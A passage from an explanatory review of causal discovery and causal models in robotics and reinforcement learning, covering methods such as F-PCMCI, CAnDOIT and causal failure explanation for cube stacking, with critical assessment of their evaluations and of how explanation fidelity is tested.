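Faster sampling separates the reactions but increases the number of possible causal arrows to check. In THÖR, a dataset of people walking and carrying packages in a mock warehouse, the sensors took 100 readings per second, so a reaction after half a second comes 50 steps later. With eight variables and delays of up to 50 steps, there are 8 × 8 × 50 = 3,200 possible arrows, compared with 64 for a delay of one step. Castri, Mghames and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Causal Discovery from Robot Sensor Data in Dynamic Scenarios*,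 therefore thinned out the readings until a delay of one step was enough.

### Eighty minutes on a laptop

Even with the thinned THÖR data, PCMCI took almost 80 minutes on a laptop to find a graph. A robot that needed the graph to explain an encounter would not have it until long after the other person had left.

Castri and colleagues sped up the search with F-PCMCI, or filtered PCMCI, which first makes a shortlist of possible causes. The filter uses transfer entropy, a measure of how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about Y when the past of everything else is known:

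TE(X → Y) = H(Y(t) | past of everything except X) − H(Y(t) | past of everything)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For each variable, the filter picks the source with the highest transfer entropy, then the next highest, and stops when no remaining source is statistically significant. It drops any variable that has no links, not even to its own past, and passes the rest to PCMCI, along with the shortlist of sources. PCMCI still determines the final links, because autocorrelation and other variables distort transfer entropy, making it a poor measure of a cause's strength.

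| Data | Result | PCMCI | F-PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain signals, 5 variables | F1 score | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Simulated brain signals, 5 variables | Time | 90 min 50 s | 38 min 52 s |
| People in the mock warehouse, 8 variables | Prediction error | 0.371 | 0.358 |
| People in the mock warehouse, 8 variables | Time | 79 min 45 s | 17 min 33 s |

The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found, and a perfect graph scores 1. F-PCMCI also did better on two systems of equations with three to seven variables.

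Nobody knows the true graph for the warehouse, so Castri and colleagues gave each graph to a neural network and measured how well the network predicted people's movements. Without a graph, its error was 0.400. Good predictions are only weak evidence that the arrows are right, as the network with the dashboard light showed. Some arrows are also true by definition. The researchers calculated the risk of collision, one of the variables, from the person's speed and the nearest obstacle. An arrow from speed to risk therefore describes their formula, although an arrow from risk back to speed may describe how people behave.

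### Causes that the sensors miss

Suppose the corridor floor is wet. The robot drives more slowly, people walk more carefully, and the robot has no sensor for water. In its log, the robot's speed will appear to affect theirs. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that both F-PCMCI and PCMCI will find a false connection if the confounder, here the wet floor, isn't among the starting variables. *CausalCity*, a driving simulator by McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021), lets researchers create this problem on purpose, for example by making road wetness affect the cars' speeds and stopping distances.

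The adjustment formula works when the robot records the confounder. In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) simulated a robot whose speed, battery and obstacles are related in the same way as the delivery robot's. They varied the chance of an obstacle from 10% to 50% and ran 50 trips at each level. At every level, P(drain | do(speed)) predicted battery use with less error than P(drain | speed). They also say that their model omits battery temperature, and that the robot would have to relearn the graph if such a factor mattered.

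Even when the log omits a confounder, a robot can at least avoid inferring a false causal link. LPCMCI, another extension of PCMCI, allows for hidden common causes and marks the links it can't interpret, much as FCI does. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences*, instead add the hidden influences to the equations as extra variables and estimate them. They assume that the recorded variables never affect the hidden ones. This is reasonable for the weather but not for a pedestrian's attention, because a moving robot attracts attention.

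Experiments can settle some of the links that LPCMCI leaves open. CAnDOIT, a method from Castri's group, runs LPCMCI on passive and experimental data together. For each variable X that the robot sets, it adds an artificial variable C:

X = f(usual causes of X) if C = 0, and X = C otherwise

C is 0 in the passive data and equals the value the robot imposes during an experiment, so one graph can describe both kinds of data. The program deletes C at the end. Suppose LPCMCI can't tell whether the robot's speed drains the battery or a hidden cause affects both speed and drain. If the drain changes when the robot imposes a new speed, speed is a cause. Each ambiguous link doubles the number of possible graphs, so five ambiguous links leave 32 possible graphs.

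The researchers compared CAnDOIT with LPCMCI on randomly generated systems with up to 12 recorded variables and three hidden confounders, using 25 systems for each setting. Both methods received 1,300 readings, but 300 of CAnDOIT's came from experiments. CAnDOIT produced more accurate graphs. The researchers also applied it to a simulated robot that manipulates objects. They report scores averaged over the possible experiments and scores for the experiment that gave the most accurate graph. The average is the fairer measure because a robot doesn't know the true graph and so can't pick the best experiment.

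A robot can set its own speed but not a pedestrian's. CAnDOIT can therefore help with causal links that start at the robot, but it can't directly test whether one pedestrian made another stop.

### Relationships that come and go

A person on the far side of a warehouse has no effect on the robot until they come close. People also react differently. Castri and colleagues mention that someone facing a likely collision may stop or speed up to get out of the way. If half the people slow down by 0.3 m/s and half speed up by the same amount, the average effect is zero. PCMCI with a linear test would probably remove the arrow, even though everyone reacted.

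Engineers could learn a new graph whenever the situation changes, but the robot would then have to do its own analysis. ROS-Causal, also from Castri's group, is software for the Robot Operating System that collects sensor data and runs causal discovery on board. Castri and colleagues report that two minutes of observation captured representative movements in a study with ROS-Causal. The software finds graphs but doesn't use them to make decisions while the robot is running.

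Castri, Mghames and Bellotto (2023), in *From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics*, propose going further and updating the graph every few minutes:

1. Run PCMCI on the latest batch of data. Save the graph with a p-value for each link, and delete the data to free memory.
2. Repeat this with the next batch, and compare the new graph with the saved one.
3. If the situation hasn't changed, keep the version of each link with the lower p-value, and plan experiments on the least certain links.
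4. If the situation has changed, build a new graph, reusing any old links that still fit.

They didn't test the proposal, and the third step looks risky. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong relationship. But if a link doesn't exist and the threshold is 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent batches will pass is 64%, and the rule would keep that result. Deleting the data also prevents the robot from checking an old link against a variable that later turns out to matter.

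### One car follows another

Short recordings contain few interactions. In *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) measured how much this affects causal discovery. They tested ten discovery methods, including PCMCI, on a very simple traffic scene in which one car follows another and a third drives independently. The follower responds when the leader changes speed, so the correct graph has a single arrow, from leader to follower.

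A causal graph of three cars has six possible arrows. Flipping a coin for each would give an average F1 score of about 0.24, and a graph with the correct arrow and one false arrow scores 0.67. The best methods scored close to 1 on simulated scenes, but no method averaged more than about 0.565 on real recordings.

Howard and Kunze mainly blame two differences between the simulated and real scenes. The simulated scenes lasted 50 to 70 seconds and contained 12 interactions between leader and follower, while the real ones typically lasted 30 seconds or less and contained a few at most. The simulated follower always reacted after half a second, whereas real drivers' reaction times vary. One of the ten methods, CD-NOD, is designed to exploit changing relationships, but it did relatively poorly too, because it can't learn much about change from a scene with only one interaction.

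In a second study, *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023), they stopped looking for patterns in continuous speed readings and looked at separate decisions instead. They used 3,396 scenes from German highways, and their program works as follows:

1. Find each driver's decisions. A decision is a change in speed of at least 1 m/s that takes at least one second, with an acceleration or deceleration of at least 0.2 m/s².
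2. Pair each decision with every later decision by another driver.
3. Simulate the scene four times: with both decisions, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither.
4. Draw an arrow if the two cars collide in at least one of the runs with a single decision, but not in the runs with both or neither.

Here are the four runs for a leader and a follower who both brake:

| Leader brakes | Follower brakes | Result |
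|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No collision |
| Yes | No | Collision |
| No | Yes | No collision |
| No | No | No collision |

The follower needed to brake only because the leader braked, so the program draws an arrow from the leader to the follower. If both cars speed up, the collision happens in the run where only the follower speeds up.

This test needs only one interaction because the program doesn't have to learn from repetition that following drivers brake. The researchers built that in by assuming that drivers want to avoid collisions. The simulated cars don't react to one another, so a missing reaction shows up as a crash.

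The collision test had an average F1 score of 0.649, about 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS, the best of the earlier methods on these scenes. It took 3.16 seconds per scene, compared with 0.41 for DYNOTEARS. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier methods had no information about collisions or about what drivers want.

A score of 0.649 still leaves many errors. The test can't detect a follower who slows down only to keep a comfortable distance, because there would be no crash if the follower didn't slow down. A second version, which scored each simulated future by speed and time to collision, might have caught such cases, but it reached only 0.514. Combining the two gave 0.643, and the combination did best when the second test was strictest. Howard and Kunze didn't check separately whether the program identified the drivers' decisions correctly, so some of the errors may come from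 that first step.

Some of the answers used to score the methods may also be wrong. The researchers selected scenes automatically, looking for pairs of cars in a convoy with a large enough relative change in speed, and assumed that the leader had influenced the follower. If both drivers braked for a traffic jam further ahead, the jam was a confounder, and a method that correctly drew no arrow between the cars would have lost points.

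### A robot that varies its own signals

Howard and Kunze used a simulator because a car can't brake at random on a public road to see who reacts. Indoor experiments are less dangerous but still slow. Castri and colleagues estimate that learning their graph from scratch on a real robot would have taken about two hours of continuous recording and six minutes of computing, so they learned it in simulation.

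Some experiments are easy to run, though, because a robot controls its own lights and sounds. Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, studied a simulated robot that can flash a light to ask pedestrians to make way. It crossed a busy corridor junction 100 times. On 29 crossings, suitcases were in the way, and they can't respond to a light. The robot signalled with probability 0.65 if the gap ahead was narrower than 1.15 metres, and never signalled otherwise.

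| Suitcases | Signal | Crossings | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52 | 51 |
| No | Yes | 19 | 19 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 19 | 5 |

The robot succeeded on 63% of crossings with a signal and 84% without one, so the signal appears to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points. But the suitcases made the robot signal more often and blocked its way. After adjusting for them, Baldo and colleagues estimate that the signal raises the success rate by 6 points. A robot that relied on the unadjusted figures might give its signal as the reason for a failed crossing, and might stop signalling.

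The evidence for a benefit is weak. Most of it comes from the crossings with suitcases, where the robot succeeded 5 times out of 19 with the signal and once out of 10 without it. If the signal had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur about 30% of the time. The simulated pedestrians also always obeyed the light, and real ones may not.

The design is more valuable than the result because chance alone decided whether the robot signalled when the gap looked too narrow. If we compare only those crossings, we don't need to know about the suitcases or any other hidden cause. The misleading 21 points came from including crossings on which the robot had no reason to signal. Because it had no reason to signal when the way looked clear, the data can't show whether a signal helps then. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the robot should occasionally signal on those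 crossings too.

Estimating this one effect is far easier than learning a whole graph. The study's six yes-or-no variables can form 3,781,503 different graphs without loops, and 100 crossings are too few to reliably identify the right one. The researchers instead wrote the graph themselves, based on how they had built the simulator, and used the data only to estimate the effect of the signal.

As a check, they also searched for the graph that best fitted the data, after restricting which way some arrows could point. The search found five of their six arrows. It missed the arrow from the space available to the success of the crossing, which is the last step by which the signal is supposed to help. It also added an arrow from the crowd before the robot's choice to the crowd after it. This is plausible because, without a signal, the two readings were less than a tenth of a second apart and would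 nearly always agree. Including the extra arrow raises the estimated benefit from 6 to 11 points, but the higher figure covers only situations in which the robot sometimes signalled and sometimes didn't.

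## Can a robot reuse a causal model in a new place?

Engineers would like to learn a robot's causal graph once, preferably in a simulator, and then use it in every building where the robot works. They can do this if the graph's arrows stay the same from place to place and only the probabilities change, an assumption called structural invariance.

Suppose the delivery robot from the first example moves to a building where obstacles block the corridor on 10% of trips instead of 40%. The robot and its battery work exactly as before:

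| | Old building | New building |
|---|---|---|
| High drain among trips that happened to be fast | 36% | 31% |
| High drain among trips that happened to be slow | 52% | 34% |
| High drain if every trip were fast | 50% | 35% |
| High drain if every trip were slow | 30% | 15% |

The correlation between slow driving and high drain almost disappears in the new building, although the battery hasn't changed. An engineer with the causal graph needs to remeasure only the frequency of obstacles. If the new building also has thick carpets, the drain probabilities change too, but the arrows in the graph stay the same.

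This works because a causal graph splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table for each factor. Each factor can change without the others changing, like the equations of a structural causal model (SCM).

### Why the cube fell

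Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, use such a network to explain a robot's failures. The robot's main task is to stack one cube on another. In a physics simulator, they dropped a cube 20,000 times, choosing its two sideways offsets, the drop height and the colours at random to rule out confounding. A discovery algorithm then drew arrows to success from the two offsets and the height, but not from the colours. The program divided each offset into five intervals and the height into seven, and estimated the probability of success for each combination.

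After a failed attempt, the program looks for the nearest settings that would probably have worked:

1. Find the interval that contains each value of the failed attempt.
2. Move one variable by one interval and look up the new probability of success.
3. If no single move raises the probability above 0.8, try combinations of two moves, then three, and so on.
4. Stop at the first combination that passes, and report how it differs from the failed attempt.

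This is a breadth-first search, which checks all nearer options before any farther one. In one example, the robot drops a cube from 5 cm, 1.5 cm off centre, and the network predicts a 0.58 probability of success. Lowering the drop to the next interval, 3.2 to 4.5 cm, raises the probability to 0.91, so the explanation is that the robot stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube one interval closer to the centre would also have been enough. Both explanations are correct, and the program gives the user whichever one it tries first.

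These explanations always explain why the attempt failed rather than succeeded, so the foil is built in. They describe what the placement did to the cube but not why the gripper was off centre, which might be due to an inaccurate sensor or motor.

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then tested the network on two real robots without retraining it, so they reused the probabilities as well as the arrows. Each robot tried to stack cubes 180 times, at 36 combinations of offset and height. The network's predictions matched the real success rates with a score of 71% for a TIAGo service robot and 69% for a UR3 arm. The score measures how close the probabilities were, not the share of explanations that were right.

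Drop height affected success in the real world as it did in the simulator, but the model's probabilities were inaccurate, especially at greater heights. Real cubes began to fall more often at drops of about 2 or 3.5 cm, which is lower than in the simulator. "Too high" is therefore a sound explanation of the failed drop from 5 cm, but the suggested 3.2 to 4.5 cm may still be too high for a real robot.

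In the second task, dropping a ball into a plate, bowl or glass, the network scored 72% on the TIAGo robot. The discovery algorithm found links among the container's type, height, size and curvature but couldn't determine their direction, so the researchers set it by hand.

### Moving the cube before it falls

A robot can run the same search before it acts. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the program predicts the probability that a planned placement will succeed. If the probability is too low, the program instead places the cube in the middle of the nearest successful intervals. In simulation, this cut the failure rate with a single cube from 74% to 1.9%.

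The researchers also simulated towers of three cubes stacked on a fourth, where a small error in placing the first cube may not topple the tower until the robot adds the third. Without corrections, 81% of the towers failed. A network that covered all three placements reduced this to 20%. The single-cube network, applied three times, reduced it to 18% with a twentieth of the data.

The larger network can explain some failures that the smaller one can't. In one test on a real robot, each cube was 1 cm off along both horizontal axes, always in the same diagonal direction from the cube below. Each placement looked fine on its own, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The larger network identified the first cube as the cause. When the robot corrected only that cube, the tower stood in all three trials.

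But the larger network also predicted failure for about 98% of the simulated towers, including 91% of those that would have stood, so the robot corrects almost every tower. A rule that always centres the cube and drops it from a low height might do as well, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro didn't compare their method with one.

Their experiments also give a reason for caution about treating arrows as invariant, because a graph learned from data can change when only the way of collecting the data has changed. In the single-cube experiment, about a third of the drops started below 3.7 cm. In the tower experiment, two-thirds started below 3.6 cm, and the arrow from height to success disappeared. The physics hadn't changed, but height has little effect on the outcome when drops are low. New arrows also appeared from the success of one cube to the success of the next, because the simulator stopped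 each run as soon as a cube fell.

### Two minutes in a new corridor

In their 2026 study of a TIAGo robot among crowds, Castri and colleagues kept the causal graph they had learned in a simulator but measured the probabilities again in the real world. They simulated an hour of a poster session and an hour of a buffet, then ran a version of PCMCI, the causal discovery method for time series. They constrained it so that time, place and obstacles could influence the robot and the crowd but not the reverse. In the resulting graph, time and place determine how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and speed affects battery use.

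The researchers report that the graph matched the dependencies they expected. This is a weak test because they had also built the simulator. It shows that the discovery method recovered the simulator's rules, but not that real crowds follow them. An earlier, more limited study provides some evidence that real crowds do, since graphs learned separately in simulation and in the real world were consistent.

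To update the probabilities, the robot recorded 20 volunteers for two minutes in each scenario, at 10 readings per second, or 1,200 readings per scenario. The program counted how often each value of a variable occurred with each combination of its direct causes, and used these frequencies as the new probabilities. People in a queue barely move between readings, so most readings add little information, and predictions of crowding were still satisfactory when the researchers kept far fewer. Two minutes of recording can't show how a crowd changes over the day, which is a more serious limit.

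The robot uses the updated model to choose a route between waypoints on its map. The cost of moving from waypoint u to waypoint v is

c(u, v) = distance + 10 × E[density at v | do(time = now)] + 5 × E[battery use | do(speed = 0.5 m/s)]

where E stands for the expected value. A standard search then finds the route with the lowest total cost.

Castri and colleagues compared this planner with two others in 200 simulated trials per scenario. One took the shortest path, and the other also kept its distance from people. The causal planner succeeded most often in all four scenarios. Two of these took place in an airport that hadn't been used to learn the graph, where the planner used probabilities from two minutes of simulated data. However, the airport ran in the same simulator as the conference, so the layout and crowds were new but the rules were much the same.

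In the real world, they compared the causal planner only with the shortest-path planner:

| Scenario | Planner | Planned route | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster session | Shortest path | 21.47 m | 3 of 9 |
| Poster session | Causal | 36.79 m | 10 of 10 |
| Buffet | Shortest path | 19.18 m | 2 of 6 |
| Buffet | Causal | 30.58 m | 9 of 9 |

The totals differ because the planners chose different routes. With the shortest-path planner, the robot drove into the crowd and gave up after 15.26 m at the poster session and 6.29 m at the buffet.

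These results appear to come from one run of each planner in each scenario, or four runs in all. A robot that gets stuck at one waypoint also misses the rest, so the waypoints don't count as separate trials. If two of the four runs succeeded and the planner made no difference, both successes would come from the causal planner by chance one time in six. Castri and colleagues leave repeated trials to future work.

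The physical runs also don't show that the robot needed a causal model. Nothing in the graph causes the time of day, so do(time = now) gives the same prediction as observing the time. An ordinary table of average crowding by time and place would have predicted the same crowds, but the shortest-path planner had no such forecast.

The causal calculation matters for battery use, as the simulated test mentioned earlier shows. In ordinary records, a robot at top speed has usually met no obstacle, so P(L | S), the probability of battery use L given speed S, gives obstacles too little weight. P(L | do(S)), the probability of L when the speed is set to S, corrects this error. But in the physical runs, the robot used so little battery that the correction made no practical difference.

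### A model of what people think of the robot

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) applies the cube-stacking method to people's judgments of a robot's competence. The data come from 60 people who followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality and rated it at random moments, giving 2,964 samples. This was too little data to learn the arrows reliably, so the researchers drew the graph by hand and learned only the probabilities. In their graph, the direct causes of perceived competence are the robot's starting angle to the goal, its total rotation, and how its direction and distance to the goal change over eight seconds.

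The network predicted high or low ratings slightly better than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.73. When the network predicts a low rating, a breadth-first search looks for the most similar motion with at least a 90% chance of a high rating. The search skips combinations with too few examples in the data.

To test these alternatives, the researchers showed people online videos of the original and altered motions and asked how competent the robot would have seemed to its follower. In ten scenes that the network had correctly marked as low, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. In ten that it had wrongly marked as low, the rating rose from 2.69 to 3.42. The second result is a problem for the study because the followers had rated those ten original motions highly, so the online viewers were evidently poor judges of what the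 followers thought.

The graph also leaves out walls and pedestrians. This breaks the assumption that there are no hidden confounders, because a wall can both make a robot turn away from its goal and affect how competent the turn looks. In one of the 20 scenes, the altered motion sent the robot towards a wall.

Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, put a reduced version of this network on a real TIAGo robot in office corridors, without retraining it. They removed the variables for the follower's movement and the clarity of the robot's intentions. Both are effects of the other variables, so removing them doesn't alter the predictions of competence. The method is called online causal adaptation, but neither the arrows nor the probabilities adapt. What changes is the robot's velocity:

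1. Predict the next eight seconds of motion from the current velocity.
2. If the predicted probability of seeming competent is below 0.5, search for a similar motion that scores higher.
3. Drive at the new velocity for one second, then predict again.

This relies on a stronger assumption than Castri and colleagues' method does, because ratings from a virtual warehouse must also apply to a real corridor where nobody is following the robot. Some evidence supports this assumption. The researchers labelled 57 short recordings of the robot by hand, and the network's output agreed closely with their labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 at the best threshold (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

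They then compared the robot's normal navigation with the adapted version over ten routes of each type:

| Route | Predicted competence | Time spent stationary | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 93% → 81% | 1% → 6% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Corner | 25% → 65% | 47% → 11% | 0.97 → 0.88 |
| Obstacle | 74% → 88% | 12% → 8% | 0.87 → 0.97 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. The adapted robot was more efficient around obstacles, had mixed results at corners and was less efficient on straight routes, where the normal system was already close to ideal. Liang and colleagues write that unnecessary turning also improved at corners, but in their table it rises from 0 to 0.142.

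Predicted competence isn't independent evidence of improvement, because the program chooses velocities to raise that number. The comparison also leaves out routes on which the robot failed to reach its goal, apart from one near miss. As in the video study, the network sometimes steered the robot towards a wall, and it still lacked the same variable in the new building.

### When the arrows change

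Updating the probabilities in a causal graph can remove the effect of an arrow but can't add a missing arrow. Suppose a graph has an arrow from pushing a door to the door opening, and the robot moves to a building where every door is locked. After enough failed pushes, the updated probability table will give the same probability of the door opening with and without a push, so the unnecessary arrow does no harm. If the arrow had been missing from the start, the table would have no entry for pushing, and new data could not add one.

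This is a risk for graphs learned in simulators. Baldo and colleagues ran their corridor study in the same crowd simulator as Castri and colleagues. They explain that suitcases are invisible to the simulated pedestrians, so their graph has no arrow from the suitcases to the crowd. Real people walk around suitcases, and a robot that updated only its probabilities could never learn this. Castri and colleagues acknowledge that if people began to obstruct their robot on purpose, it would have to relearn the graph, but they don't give it a way to detect that this has happened.

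One solution is to learn several graphs and a rule for choosing between them. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the locked door as its example. A neural network sorts states into groups, and each group has its own probability for every arrow in the graph. The agent earns a curiosity reward for experiments in states where these probabilities are most uncertain. After each experiment, the program raises an arrow's probability if the intervention helped to predict the supposed effect.

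They prove that experiments can identify a graph if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets the variable at one end but not the other. In their tests, using too many groups did little harm, but using too few made predictions much worse.

In a simulated system whose causal links depend on the state of its objects, the method predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy in the easiest setting, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The standard deviations were 14 and 10 percentage points over eight runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The method also earned the highest reward in a simulated robot-arm task, 3.19 compared with 2.85 for the next best method.

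Zhao and colleagues argue that arrows often only seem to change because the model leaves out relevant variables. If the model includes the lock, a single graph is enough, with arrows from both the push and the lock to the opening of the door. Whether arrows stay the same depends partly on which variables the model includes. Their method chooses a graph based on the observed state, so it can't choose between graphs if a locked door looks exactly like an unlocked one. They also acknowledge that a robot can't reach some states and that experiments take resources.

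### Planning with many possible graphs

If a robot can't tell which causal graph is right, it can plan with many. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) allows arrows only from the current state and action to the next state. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables and one action, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible arrows and about a million possible graphs. The method stores a probability for each arrow instead of listing the graphs. Whenever it predicts the next state, it draws a new graph from these probabilities and hides the inputs that have no arrow to the variable being predicted.

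The probabilities come from Integrated Gradients, a feature-importance method. The researchers first train a network with every connection available. For input i and output j, the score is

IGᵢⱼ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂Mⱼ(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

where M is the network and α scales all the inputs from zero to their actual values. The score adds up how sensitive the output is to input i along the way. The program then rescales the scores to lie between 0.02 and 0.98 and treats them as probabilities.

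This confuses the strength of an input's effect with the probability that it is a cause. An input can definitely be a cause and still have a weak effect. In the cart example, the true graph has an arrow from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity, but the method gave it a low probability. A network can also rely on an input that isn't a cause at all, like the dashboard light. Murillo-González and colleagues call their model "causally-informed" and say that it doesn't strictly follow causal theory.

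Using a single fixed graph instead of several still made performance 3.2% worse on the cart and 5.8% worse on a simulated arm that pushes an object. The researchers also changed how strongly a simulated vehicle responded to its controls, and their model's predictions worsened less than those of other learned models. But this test changed only the strength of the arrows, not which arrows exist. The program also draws each arrow independently, so it can't represent a situation like the locked door, in which several arrows might disappear together.

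### Which of these robots explain themselves?

Only the cube-stacking work by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro produces explanations for people. Its search returns intervals, and the researchers leave the task of automatically putting them into words to future work. They didn't test the explanations on users. The model of perceived competence could supply reasons for a change of motion, but the participants saw only the motion. Liang and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell users its estimate of its own competence, but their robot doesn't. The systems by Castri and colleagues, Murillo-González and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues use causal models only to predict or plan.

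Castri and colleagues' planner has the information needed to answer a contrastive question. At the poster session, it chose a route of 36.79 m over one of 21.47 m. The planner gives a density of one person per square metre the same weight as 10 m of driving. Assuming that the longer route used at least as much battery, the planner must have predicted that the shorter route would be more crowded by at least 1.5 people per square metre, summed over its waypoints. "I went the long way because I expected a crowd" would therefore be a correct account of how the robot chose its route, and not a rationalisation like the one suspected in StarCraft II, because the planner chooses a route by comparing these numbers. It would not explain how the robot swerved around a person on the way, because a separate program controls those movements.

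## How can a causal explanation be checked against the agent?

Castri and colleagues' planner compares numbers that an engineer can read, so the engineer can check an explanation of its route with simple arithmetic. A neural network has no such readable numbers, so an explanation of its choice is a hypothesis that needs testing. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does or computes. Researchers test it by predicting the agent's actions, by comparing a learned causal graph with a known one, by changing the agent's surroundings, and by changing its internal activity. These tests differ in which wrong explanations they can rule out.

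### Predicting the next action

A good description of an agent should help to predict what it does next. Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models this way on six tasks. The models have no equation for the policy, so the researchers needed a rule for turning the other equations into a prediction:

1. Put the current state into every equation.
2. Compare each equation's result with the current value of the variable it predicts.
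3. Predict the action whose equation shows the largest difference.

The rule assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the biggest effect. The researchers tried three kinds of equation, and these are the best scores for each task:

| Task | Number of actions | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% |
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1% |
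| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 (continuous) | 56.9% |

These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't report a baseline. If the StarCraft II agent chose the same action 90% of the time, a model that always guessed that action would score 90%. The published rule also compares variables in different units, such as supply depots and destroyed buildings, without rescaling them.

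Zhang and colleagues did include baselines when they tested CausalXRL. For each direct cause of the action in a local graph, their program fits a separate model that predicts the action. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to causes with stronger arrows. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
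| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best in three of the four tasks, but the causal graph may not be the reason. Its predictions come from BART's many regression trees, while the baseline is a single tree. A fairer baseline would be BART with all the features and no graph. Each BART model also received variables that the graph did not list as causes of the action, so the predictions don't rely on the graph's causes alone. The tests left out situations in which the graph had no arrow into the action and so offered no explanation.

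Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation is causal. Suppose the delivery robot from the first example has a warning lamp that lights up whenever the corridor is blocked, and its policy ignores the lamp. The corridor is blocked on 40% of trips, and the robot drives slowly on 80% of blocked trips and 10% of clear ones. A surrogate that predicts slow driving when the corridor is blocked is right on 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86% of trips. A surrogate that predicts slow driving when the lamp is on is right on the same trips. One that always predicts fast driving is right on 62%. These scores rule out the constant guess, but they can't show whether the robot responds to the obstacle or the lamp, because the lamp is on in the log exactly when the corridor is blocked.

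Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior" and say that the graphs aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. Predicting the agent's actions is a reasonable test of a surrogate, but it doesn't test the surrogate's answers to what-if questions, which are the main reason for making it causal.

### Recovering a known graph

Researchers who build an environment themselves know its causal arrows, so they can count a program's mistakes. The F1 score from the robot studies combines precision, the share of reported arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of true arrows that the program found:

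F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Another common measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts how many arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph.

In the earlier graph, an obstacle and a broken lift both make the robot late, and lateness leads to complaints. If a program finds all three connections but points the lift's arrow the wrong way, its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.67, and the distance is 1. Plain accuracy over all possible arrows would be misleading here. Four variables have twelve possible arrows, so a graph with no arrows would be right about nine of them, or 75%.

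De Haan and colleagues checked a graph in this way after adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that imitate an expert. The expert's choice doesn't depend on this extra input, so a correct graph should leave it out. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is 16,384 for their simulated hopping robot. They trained one network to handle all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

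G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs count as causes, and multiplying the inputs by G blanks out the others. The program picks a set of causes, runs the matching policy for an episode, and records the total reward. After each episode, it uses linear regression to update its estimate of how much each input helps. Within tens of episodes, it found the true causes in both the hopping task and MountainCar, and left out the previous action.

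In Pong, the inputs were 30 numbers that a second network had extracted from the screen, so nobody had a list of which ones mattered. The researchers randomly changed the numbers that the program had marked as irrelevant and turned the result back into pictures. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit that displayed the previous action changed. When they instead changed the same number of inputs chosen at random, the ball and paddles changed too.

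The search depends on having suitable variables. When the researchers replaced each of MountainCar's inputs with a mixture of all of them, the reward after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145.

This method links the graph to the agent, because the final policy can't use inputs that the graph leaves out. Most explanation methods, including action influence models, have no such link.

### Breaking the correlation

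The network that brakes when the dashboard light comes on is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that merely accompanies the real reason for an action. A faithful explanation of this network has to mention the light. Someone who didn't know how the network worked might consider two explanations, which make these predictions:

| Pedestrian ahead | Dashboard light | If it brakes for pedestrians | If it brakes for the light |
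|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Brakes | Brakes |
| No | Off | Drives on | Drives on |
| Yes | Off | Brakes | Drives on |
| No | On | Drives on | Brakes |

Nearly all the recorded scenes match the top two rows, where the explanations agree. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to create the situations in the other rows, much as Atrey and colleagues altered video games to test claims based on saliency maps.

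Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, partly automate this kind of test. Their program works as follows:

1. Find critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it could reach next.
2. In each critical state, set one feature to a new value, which breaks its correlation with whatever normally determines it. Keep the altered state only if the agent has seen it at most once.
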